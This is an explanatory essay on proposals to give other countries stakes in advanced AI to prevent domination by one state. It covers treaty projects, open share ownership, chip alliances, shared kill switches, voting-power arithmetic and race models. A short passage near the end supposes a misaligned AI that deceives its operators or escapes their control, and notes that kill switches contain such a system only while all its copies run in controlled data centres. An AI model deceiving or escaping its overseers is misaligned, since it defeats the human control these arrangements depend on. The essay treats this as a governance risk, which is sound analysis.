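# Giving other countries a stake in advanced AI to prevent domination by one

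## What a national stake in advanced AI is, and why some want it shared

A national stake in advanced AI is anything that gives one country a lasting interest in, or a say over, how another country builds and uses its most capable AI systems. Companies in the United States and China do most of the leading work in AI, and nearly every other country will either use what those companies build or compete with countries that do. Some researchers in international AI governance conclude that the leading country should give others a real share of the gains or real influence over the technology, and several of them think this would serve the leader too. They argue that sharing is fairer, and that one state, or a small group that has captured it, will find it harder to dominate the others if many countries hold a share that the leader cannot easily take back.

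A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres), and running it for millions of users takes more. The lead state is the country whose companies or government have the most capable systems, currently the United States. A middle power is a country with significant economic or diplomatic influence that does not lead in AI, such as Japan, the Netherlands or India. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. No country has one today, and researchers disagree about whether AI could produce one.

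### Who holds the computing power

Compute is easier to measure than capability, so researchers use it as a rough guide to who can build frontier models. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' views rather than the OECD's, reports that US firms controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute in October 2025, while China had 15% and Europe 5%. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page collecting the research group Epoch AI's work on the subject, has a newer estimate, dated 27 October 2026, that draws on customs records. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference between 15% and 10% is weak evidence that China has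 lost ground.

The distribution is more lopsided when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the cumulative power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, but this leaves out chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that by then China had received smuggled chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, the common unit for comparing chips, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's total compute. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024. So if the US government offered to share American AI, it would be offering something that mostly belongs to a few companies.

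Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found that all the major AI data centres publicly reported across Europe appear to have less computing power combined than the single cluster that serves Amazon and Anthropic. However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that its own national totals are only a partial guide to who can use computing power, because firms can rent distant machines over the internet. A country may also have very little control over a data centre it hosts.

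The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes a choice between dependency and weakness for countries without their own frontier models. If a country adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier's home state could take its data, restrict the service, withhold the best capabilities, build foreign values into the models, or impose poor terms of trade. If a country holds back to avoid these risks, its economy and armed forces may fall further behind each year. Giving such countries a stake in advanced AI is one proposed way to avoid both outcomes.

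### Four kinds of stake

The proposals differ in what they would put into other countries' hands. Nearly all of them come down to some mixture of these:

- Money: a share of AI companies' revenue or profits, a slice of the taxes on them, or equity in the companies themselves.
- Access: the use of frontier models, or of the chips and know-how needed to build and run them.
- Votes: a formal say over what the lead state's developers build, when they release it and what anyone may do with it.
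- Dependence: a situation in which the lead state needs something the other country holds, such as a machine, a material, a skilled workforce or a market.

Work on benefit sharing, which means passing on AI's gains to countries that did not build it, usually deals with money and access. The fullest survey, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the options into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems and financial proceeds. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might offer other states, includes votes under the heading of seats at the table. These seats range from an invitation to an ethics working group to decision rights over deployment, and only the decision rights would bind anyone.

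Dependence is the only kind of stake that the lead state does not grant. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued for it in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that even a very capable AI has to work through the physical world. Someone must test the medicines it designs and build the plants that make them, and the same goes for robots and weapons. In his view, Europeans, South Koreans and Japanese are good at occupying such bottlenecks, and a country that holds one has a long-term asset that creates at least some mutual dependency.

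The four differ most in whether they give their holder leverage, meaning the ability to harm another state's interests enough to change its decisions. A country whose hospitals and tax office run on an American model may benefit greatly from it, but only the United States gains leverage. Washington could harm the hospitals at once by ordering the provider to cut the service, whereas a country that cancelled its own subscription in protest would do its hospitals the same harm and the provider would lose only one customer. The Netherlands does have leverage, because it is home to ASML, whose machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If the Dutch refused to export those machines, they would hurt the chipmakers on which American AI companies rely, and those chipmakers could not simply buy from someone else.

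A benefit that the giver can withdraw may leave the recipient worse off than before. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that plans around promised benefits neglects its alternatives, and so becomes more vulnerable if the promise fails. A withdrawal of access in June 2026 made this worry more concrete. But access appeals to the giver because it can be revoked. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists revocable access among the ways the United States could share models without losing its technological edge. A foreign user who reaches a model over the internet can be cut off at any time, whereas a user with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) can run it without permission. The features that make sharing safe for the lead state are largely the ones that deprive other countries of leverage.

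The same essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it, but acknowledges that the line is blurry. A very large payment that nobody can revoke starts to resemble power-sharing. Equity that a foreign government holds beyond the reach of American courts would be a more secure stake than an annual grant. A vote is secure only if the lead state cannot ignore the result, so some designs back votes with physical controls over data centres. Revocable access is still a stake, because it gives a country an interest in the lead state's success and perhaps a reason to stay out of a race, but it provides no leverage.

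### Fairness and strategy

People who want AI's benefits shared often have different goals. Dennis and colleagues sort their motives into three groups, two of which they call altruistic. One is inclusive growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI's gains may go mainly to countries that already have the computers and networks to use it, and to owners of capital at the expense of workers whose jobs it automates. The other is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs.

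The remaining group is geopolitical, and contains four aims that a lead state might pursue out of self-interest:

- to bring other countries into international safety standards, by making access conditional on joining;
- to make racing less tempting, by softening the cost of losing;
- to improve collective security, for instance by sharing AI that defends against cyberattacks or detects new pathogens;
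- to win partners, markets and diplomatic support against a rival.

Countries have shared even with rivals when both sides gain. The United States gives China, among others, data from its tracking of objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. The idea of using AI access as an incentive to join a governance regime also predates this survey. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) raised it but called it speculative.

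A fair share of the benefits of advanced AI would not by itself give countries the kind of stake that restrains a dominant power. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes the most developed moral argument for sharing, that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. It gives five grounds for this claim: human rights, beneficence, the luck of where a person is born, the shared stock of human knowledge on which every invention draws, and the injustice of existing global economic arrangements. The paper treats the right to decide how the technology is governed as a separate claim, though probably a sound one too. A dominant power could therefore fully satisfy the claim to benefit, for example by sending money and medicine to every country, while keeping all the important decisions for itself.

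Strategic motives for sharing AI do not reliably lead governments to oppose domination either. Winning partners, one of the four geopolitical aims, can work against that goal, because a recipient that depends on the lead state's systems is easier to control. Dennis and colleagues say explicitly that the coercive potential of benefit sharing looks like a defect to those who want self-determination but may look like an advantage to those with certain geopolitical motives. They come nearest to the anti-domination argument in a passing remark that a United States far ahead in AI might share benefits with competitor states to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. A government's support for sharing AI is therefore little evidence of whether it would accept a limit on its own power.

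### The dangers that stakes are meant to reduce

The most obvious risk is domination by one state. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* summarises his view that countries that own frontier AI will pull further and further ahead once it becomes a core economic input. The dominant power might then want another country's land, a military base or a resource, and that country could do very little about it if it had no economic leverage.

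A small group might also seize the leading state. A ruler normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse an order, and AI systems able to do their work would remove that check. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship as a main reason for involving several governments in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. It gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to be safer than a single democracy. First, each member fears that the others will disempower it, and so insists on checks. Second, few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random. These reasons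 support giving other countries votes, and perhaps the power to halt a project, but they don't support cash transfers, which a dictator could keep paying.

Another danger is that a rival attacks first. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China might see an interest in striking American data centres if it came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) traces the danger to fear of surprise, since an adversary may worry that one national leader could decide, alone and in secret, to use advanced AI against it. Shared decision-making would make such a move harder to prepare in secret, and could reassure the adversary without giving it any advantage. It is unclear how much the participation of Britain or Japan would reassure Beijing, since both are American allies.

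The last danger is haste at the expense of safety. Being first brings market share and geopolitical advantage, so companies and states accept more risk than would be best for everyone. Stakes might help by making second place tolerable. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also proposes using benefits to secure the American lead, so that American developers can slow down without losing it. Competitors would receive benefits for stopping certain high-risk work, and suppliers for staying loyal. Forethought likewise values a lead that would let a project pause for a few months at a critical point. A wider lead gives its holder more time for caution, but it also makes abuse and domination easier, so the case for combining it with stakes depends on those stakes actually constraining the leader.

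### The argument in four premises

Individual authors put the pieces together in different ways, but the case for stakes as a guard against domination rests on four claims:

1. A lead in AI may turn into dominance over other countries.
2. Stakes held by other countries raise the cost of dominating them and lower the reward for racing.
3. The lead state still needs other countries now, so they can obtain stakes now.
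4. Those stakes last through the period of danger.

The claim that a lead in AI may become dominance relies on compounding. If AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems, a modest head start can grow. Researchers call a very rapid version of this an intelligence explosion. Forethought illustrates the scale with AI algorithms that become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, or an economy that doubles in size every year. In a large enough explosion, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. Leicht told 80,000 Hours about a milder route, in which exclusive use of the best models for perhaps a year at a time gives one country a growing advantage in research and software. But AI may instead spread as other software has. Dennis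 and colleagues note that by January 2025, people in most countries could already use the leading American chatbots. If diffusion stays that fast and includes the most capable systems, the fairness arguments still hold, but the risk of dominance is much smaller.

Stakes would make domination less attractive if a leader that broke its promises lost supplies, partners or income that it valued. They would discourage racing if a country expected to gain more from its share than from a risky attempt to win outright. The effect on racing also depends on the kind of stake. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling in which transferring AI technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, and so tempts the laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Sharing money has this effect less directly than sharing chips or know-how, though a government can spend money on chips.

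The best evidence that the leader still needs other countries is the chip supply chain. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If the United States went ahead alone, according to Forethought, supplier countries and others could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, sell to China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or close their markets. Forethought acknowledges that many of these moves lie far outside what governments would now consider. They become plausible if those countries' leaders come to believe that AGI is near and that exclusion means total disempowerment. Middle powers would therefore be most willing to use their leverage when alarm is highest, but by then the leader may need them less and want control more.

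The fourth claim, that stakes would last, is the hardest to establish. Advanced AI could help the leading country replace the foreign machines and skills on which it depends. *Sharing the AI Windfall* speculates that it might also bring new weapons, enormous wealth or even immunity to nuclear attack, and so let the leader break nearly any agreement with few consequences. If other governments merely believe this, they may refuse deals that would otherwise have suited them. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem, in which a promise fails because everyone knows that the party making it will later be strong enough to break it. The fourth claim also conflicts with the first, because the more completely AI lets one country dominate, the fewer stakes will survive to restrain it. The argument is therefore most plausible in a middle range of cases, where AI gives the leader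 enough power to threaten other countries but leaves it in need of their factories, workers or consent for some years.

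## Proposed arrangements: who would get money, access or votes

Any plan to share advanced AI has to deal with the possibility that the leading state will later take back its concessions. Five designs are meant to prevent this. One relies on a treaty organisation with physical controls over its data centres, another on company law, a third on benefits that depend on good behaviour, a fourth on allies' freedom to leave, and the last on off switches held by many countries.

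### A treaty organisation with shareholders

The most detailed design is the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal, written for Forethought, for an international project to build AGI. He models it on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a global satellite network. A small group of democracies would first form a coalition, reach an agreement with the United States, and then invite everyone else. MacAskill wants the coalition to come first because its members would bargain better together than separately.

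The project would have nine founding members. Five are English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are essential to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill hopes to bring China in as a member, but it could join later. Leaving Taiwan out is awkward because much of the plan's leverage comes from the chip supply chain, and TSMC is a major part of that chain. China, the EU and the largest companies could also join later by buying equity and accepting the rules.

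The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for all countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages, so that each sale could help pay for the next training run. Founders would pay for their shares. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. At that price, the United States would owe $520 billion and the other founders an average of about $19 billion each.

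A country would be in good standing if it did not attack members and did not train very large models without the project's permission. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP (the total number of calculations used in training), which the project could change. In return, countries in good standing would get restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of the 10% reserve would be split equally among these countries and half in proportion to population. If 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.026% of the project from the equal half. Countries that refused the terms would lose all AI-related trade with members.

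Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants this monopoly to last at least a short time, because it would let the project pause, ban some uses of AI outright and guard its models more easily. He would accept AGI arriving sooner in exchange for that control.

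The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Forethought proposes an interim arrangement because it expects people to design a better one after more thought and with AGI's help. But the commitment problem would then return, because the partners would be negotiating the permanent deal when the United States might no longer need their machines or money.

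### What the votes would be worth

In MacAskill's project, a country's votes would depend on its equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to place on the values and rules that developers train into it.

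A hypothetical example shows how much the voting threshold matters. Suppose one country has 52% of the votes and three partners have 16% each. Under a simple majority, the large country wins every vote alone. The partners can't pass or block anything, even if they combine their 48%.

If the threshold rises to two-thirds, the large country needs the support of any one of its three partners. The Banzhaf index measures each member's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without that member, then dividing this count by the total for all members. Here there are seven winning coalitions: the large country with any one partner (three coalitions), any two (three) or all three (one). The large country is essential to all seven, while each partner is essential only to the coalition in which it is the sole ally. The counts add up to ten, so the large country has 70% of the power and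 each partner has 10%.

Under an 80% rule, the large country would need two partners, and the index would be 40% for the large country and 20% for each partner. Under an 85% rule, two partners would not be enough, because they would bring the total only to 84%. Every member would then have a veto and 25% of the power, even though the votes had not changed. The partners would gain equality but risk deadlock, since any of them could hold up a decision until the others gave it something in return.

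How much deadlock matters depends on the default outcome. A model stays in the laboratory if members cannot agree to release it, but a training run continues if they cannot agree to halt it. This suggests requiring a large majority to take a dangerous step and only a minority to stop one.

The index also assumes that every coalition is equally likely. Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, so they may find it hard to oppose Washington in votes it cares about. Their real power would probably be lower than the index suggests.

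The partners get less under MacAskill's actual numbers than in the example. The nine founders together would hold 67% of the equity, just enough for a two-thirds majority. However, companies could own equity without voting. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale and only the remaining equity counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pass the two-thirds test alone. The only real limit would then be the second condition, that two-thirds of the founders agree, because the United States would still need five of the other eight. The plain-English treaty at the end of MacAskill's note leaves that condition out.

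Another gap in the treaty is that the other members could not vote to enforce the project's agreements against the United States. Enforcement is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes, and the other members could never have more than 48%. They would have to rely on physical controls.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives reasons for fixing and weighting the votes. If each person had one vote, a country could take over by growing its population. Advanced technology might make that growth very fast, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robot childcare. If each country had one vote, around 100 of the smaller countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed weights avoid both problems, but the note acknowledges that they could become badly out of proportion later.

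### Shares that anyone can buy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep AGI in the hands of companies and open their ownership to the world. In the fullest version described in his *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), a single publicly traded American company leads the field. People and government investment funds from any country, including rival states, can buy its shares, up to a high limit such as 20% per country. The US government can subsidise the company and hinder its competitors. It can still regulate the company, and even stop it from building more advanced models until it meets safety standards, but it promises not to nationalise it, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. A second version has several such companies, and Bostrom does not choose between the two.

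The shares would come in three classes. Each share would earn the same profit, but a class A share would carry one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Bostrom offers these numbers and the 20% cap only as illustrations. Everyone might be able to buy class A shares, while classes B and C could be restricted to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The company could also give class C shares to key parties as founders.

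This arrangement sharply separates money from control. If 1% of the shares were class C and the rest class A, the class C holders would have about 91% of the votes. A rival state that bought 20% of the company in class A shares would get a fifth of the profits but less than 2% of the votes. A cap on share ownership is therefore a poor guide to a government's influence, which would depend mainly on which class of shares it could buy.

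Bostrom argues that a rival with shares would have less reason to sabotage the company. If the company were worth $5 trillion, a country with a 20% holding would destroy $1 trillion of its own wealth by wrecking it. Members of that country's elite might also own shares, which would give them personal reasons to oppose an attack. A shareholding rival could also expect some of the gains if the American company won, so it would have less to fear from losing the race.

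But this would not help much if the rival's main fear were military. Dividends would hardly reassure a government that expected AGI to leave it defenceless, especially if the United States could freeze its shares in a crisis. Bostrom acknowledges that rivals might run their own AGI projects even after investing heavily in the American one and trusting it to respect their property. He claims only that shares might make those efforts somewhat smaller or less urgent, and that rivals would have stronger reasons to compete with a purely American government project. That comparison seems right to me only because a small incentive is better than none.

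Unlike a new treaty, company law already exists, so governments could start moving towards Bostrom's model at once, and investors already know roughly what their rights are. But the taxes on an American company's profits go mainly to the United States, and Bostrom concedes that other governments may prefer an Intelsat-style body for this reason.

### Chips and alliances

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI safety at home and agree to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Members would also share AI's benefits, partly to compensate countries for the burden of regulation. The proposal doesn't include a joint project or joint ownership, and other members would get no say over what American companies build.

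Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes a stricter way to enforce such a bargain in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would check each country's AI regulation, and countries that failed could not import the most advanced chips. This would work as long as the coalition controlled the supply of those chips and its members refused to sell them to anyone else.

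The United States can just as easily use chip access for purposes other than safety. In May 2025, the Trump administration repealed the previous administration's chip export rule, which sorted countries into tiers. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) recommends a new version of the tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and using chips to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states". A country that accepted safety rules in return for chips would therefore risk a later administration asking for something else.

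Belfield also proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI and chip companies. It would begin with a pilot in which the members order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a computing cluster with them and train a frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would build larger clusters and bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership, perhaps by giving it priority access to new chips. Finally, the partnership would make agreements with adversaries, and might share edited safety assessments to reassure them.

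Allies would get access to the models, either over the internet or through licensed organisations running copies in the allies' own countries. They would probably not get votes. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per state, and a mix of equal and funding-based votes, but thinks each would risk gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He expects the United States to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. He mainly compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay part of the cost and get limited access while the United States keeps first claim on the results.

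Allies would instead have the freedom to leave. They could threaten to withdraw their chipmaking equipment, researchers and energy, and perhaps build a rival project together. Belfield calls this very much a second-best option for them, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection. The threat would also weaken as the project advanced. The clusters would be in the United States, so an ally that left after paying for one would lose its investment. Allies would have the most influence before signing the first contract, when they could still set its terms.

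### Joint control of computing power

The most drastic proposal is called multi-sovereign deterrence. It assumes that states will threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that endangers them, and tries to turn those threats into an orderly system. A new international organisation would concentrate most frontier compute at a few sites and supervise all large-scale AI research there. Member states would use the resulting models for approved purposes, under monitoring. Compute quotas would eventually depend more on population and need than on present wealth.

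The organisation could enforce its rules by cutting off a country that broke them, first from the best models, then from all advanced models and finally from computing power in general. Member states would also hold remote off switches for the data centres. A minority of perhaps 30% could use them, so in a group of 30 countries any nine could force a shutdown. The plan would put the data centres far from cities because, as a last resort, a state could attack them with missiles.

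The low threshold has the advantage of making stopping easier than starting, but it would also let nine countries threaten to halt the world's AI over an unrelated dispute. Only countries with missiles that can reach the sites could use the missile option, so members would not have equal power if other ways of stopping failed. A strike on a nuclear power's data centre might also start a war. The proposal's author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

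This design would be harder to get adopted than the others because the United States would have to move most of its leading compute into a system that other countries could switch off. MacAskill and Belfield both give the United States the final say on most matters because they doubt that it would agree to less.

### The designs side by side

| Design | What it gives | To whom | What enforces it | Who is left out |
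|---|---|---|---|---|
| International project (Forethought) | Equity, profits, votes, access to models and chips | Nine founders and later members; smaller benefits for others in good standing | Treaty, founders' consent, kill switches, split encryption keys | Countries not in good standing; Taiwan as a founder |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Profits and shareholder votes | Anyone able to buy shares, with limits on the strongest voting classes | Property law, government pledges, investors' own interests, perhaps kill switches | People and countries without money to invest |
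| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | A share of AI's benefits | States that accept safety regulation and limits on proliferation | The prospect of benefits for those that comply | States that refuse the rules; no member gets control over developers |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Access to models, consultation, a share in the work | US allies and leading companies | Allies' ability to withdraw money, equipment and talent | China and other non-allies, apart from possible later agreements |
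| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Monitored access, computing quotas, power to halt projects | All member states | Loss of access, shared off switches, military threats | States that stay outside; unsupervised developers |

### If the host government seizes the project

The country that hosts the data centres could ignore everyone else's shares and votes and take control of the project. This is the most serious practical objection to the designs of MacAskill, Bostrom and Belfield, which place all or much of the equipment in the United States. The temptation would be strongest just after a breakthrough, when the project was most valuable and its foreign partners were least necessary.

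Bostrom considers seizure a real danger even for an ordinary company. The US government can already force companies to put its orders first and can block or restrict foreign investment. American defence companies protect themselves partly by spreading factories across politically important districts. An AGI company would have less support in Congress because it would employ few people for its size and might be blamed for large job losses. Bostrom proposes making seizure unpopular and unprofitable. Powerful Americans would resist it if they owned shares. A mining company in an unstable country may take on prominent local families as partners for the same reason. The AGI company could also keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad, where the US government could not easily take them.

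Legal promises would help with small violations, such as a discriminatory tax, but much less in an emergency, when Congress could change the law or a president could invoke national security. The physical safeguards are therefore more important. MacAskill would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres and put half of the computing power outside the United States. He would also encrypt the model weights and divide the means of unlocking them among the founders, so that nobody could use the weights unless six of the nine agreed.

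Bostrom describes a kill switch that no country could use alone. Each participating country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would stop if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, for instance, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the data centres.

These devices have weaknesses. A model normally has to be decrypted before it can run, so a host that secretly copied the decrypted weights could run them on chips the switch doesn't control. The host's engineers might also find a way to disable the switch over time. Using it would destroy the value of the partners' own stake, so they might hesitate. The switch is best understood as a deterrent against seizure, and it would need regular inspection to remain one.

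The United States is also unlikely to accept foreign kill switches. MacAskill admits this and offers a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. A government that seized the project would then keep most of its computing power. As with revocable access, the United States would prefer the version that restrains it least, so its partners would have to bargain for stronger safeguards while it still needs something from them.

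### Who profits and who is left out

Selling shares to the world would mostly benefit people who already have money. Bostrom accepts that poor countries would have little influence per person, but argues that the likely alternatives are worse. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. If the United States nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake, it would be about 0.96, because the other 95.8% of the world's people would have nothing.

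That is a fair argument against nationalisation but a weak one for shares. The estimate covers shares in general, and ownership of the leading AI companies may well be more concentrated among founders and early investors. Most people in the world would own nothing in either case. Votes are even more concentrated than ownership, because people who invest through funds usually let the fund's manager vote for them. Bostrom notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies.

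A country that buys shares at the market price, rather than being given them, gets more than it paid for only if the market has undervalued the company. But the shares also provide insurance, since they should pay most if AI makes the country's workers and exports less valuable. This could be very useful to Norway or Singapore, which have large investment funds, and much less useful to a country that has to borrow to invest. Charities and public funds could buy shares for poorer people, as Bostrom suggests, but somebody would have to fund the purchases. Governments could also tax the largest gains, though a tax close to 100% would be equivalent to the seizure that the model is supposed to prevent.

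MacAskill's 10% reserve is the only part of the five designs that would give countries free equity. Forethought supports such transfers for reasons of strategy as well as fairness. A country that expected to live under an AGI project's rule might steal the project's models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project's data centres. *AGI and World Government* therefore recommends large benefits for outsiders and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Belfield's alliance would benefit its members much more clearly than other countries, whose main benefit would be a lower risk of surprise attack.

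Forethought is more reluctant to give outsiders votes. It argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while expanding the coalition to all 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. This is a reasonable argument if the aim is to avoid a dictatorship, but it doesn't justify letting other governments decide the future of Indians or Nigerians, or guarantee that the founding democracies will remain democratic.

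### Capture from within and misaligned AI

Dividing power equally among states would not stop a small group from taking over one of them. Governments cast the votes in MacAskill's project, so whoever captured a government would control its votes. The group could also use the country's share of the technology to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders. The wealth from AI could make this worse by freeing governments from dependence on taxpayers, as oil income has done in some countries.

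The joint designs offer some protection because other governments could refuse to approve a model that obeyed one leader. MacAskill's draft treaty also says that the project's AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. This would stop an aspiring dictator from openly training such a model inside the project, but not necessarily from using an approved model for surveillance or propaganda at home. The treaty does promise countries in good standing that members will not use AI to persecute people on their soil, but a foreign government would have to be willing to enforce that promise.

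Company ownership creates a different risk. Forethought warns that a private AGI might by default obey the chief executive, who could outwit or ignore the board. Bostrom replies that a company and a government that both have real power can check each other, whereas a nationalised project would remove one of them. That check fails if the two work together. Multi-sovereign deterrence would do the most to prevent abuse at home, because the international organisation would monitor what states do with AI. But few governments would want foreigners watching their police and armed forces this closely, and the monitors would gain a great deal of power themselves.

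None of these arrangements makes an AI system safe if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a system deceived its operators or escaped their control, it would not matter whether one government or nine owned it. Voting lets countries settle disagreements about what AI should do, but this helps only if the AI follows their decisions.

Governance can still affect how likely such a failure is. A single project would have more time for caution, although the effect of having fewer competitors depends on conditions studied in formal models of racing. MacAskill would also require a two-thirds vote on the safety policy for the project's development work. But if one large project trained much bigger models, more would depend on a single set of safety decisions. Kill switches could also help contain a misaligned system, but only while every copy was running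 in a data centre that the switches controlled.

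## Formal models of racing, bargaining and commitment

Two claims in the case for stakes can be modeled mathematically. The first is that a country will take fewer risks to beat a rival if it has something to gain from the rival's success, and models of races show when this is true. The second is that the winner will keep its promises, which is a problem in bargaining theory. These models show what the argument has to assume and how large a stake would need to be, but they cannot predict what any government will do.

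### Racing to the precipice

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability matters most when μ is large, because dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score.

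A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A stake in the rival's success would lower e, provided the team believed it would receive what it was promised.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams slightly lowers its safety level, s. Its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and lowering s makes those wins more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is greater than 1, every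 team chooses complete safety.

With μ set at 1, the formula gives these risks of disaster:

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 50% |
| Five teams | 60% | 80% |

In this model, only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters, so halving either helps equally. A joint project such as MacAskill's would reduce both, while giving other countries a share of the profits would reduce only enmity.

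More information makes the race more dangerous in this model, because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has the most reason to cut safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or every team's. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if it knows every team's.

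Total ignorance of capabilities is hardly a policy option, so comparing private with public knowledge is more useful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that public knowledge is safer on balance, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory. States that learn about each other's capabilities may feel less pressure to race if they are far apart, but may drop their precautions if they are close. The race for advanced AI might well be highly decisive, so opening laboratories to rivals would not necessarily make them more cautious.

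### How large a stake would have to be

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a stake can change a country's decision. Two countries are level in a race. Each values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe win at x, which equals 1 − e in the model above. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar payoff for the loser, 1 minus the size of the winner's advantage.

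In a simple example, two countries race to build advanced AI, and each values its own victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's victory at x. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, so the expected value of caution is 0.5 + 0.5x. If one country cuts back on safety, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but 15% of its wins end in disaster, so its expected value is (0.7 × 0.85) + 0.3x, or 0.595 + 0.3x. Caution is therefore the better choice only if x is more than 0.475, meaning that the country values its rival's victory almost half as much as its own.

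Not all of this has to come from money. Britain might put x at 0.8 if the United States won, even if it received no payment. For a government that expected a rival's victory to mean subjugation, x might be close to zero, and receiving a fifth of the winner's profits might barely raise it.

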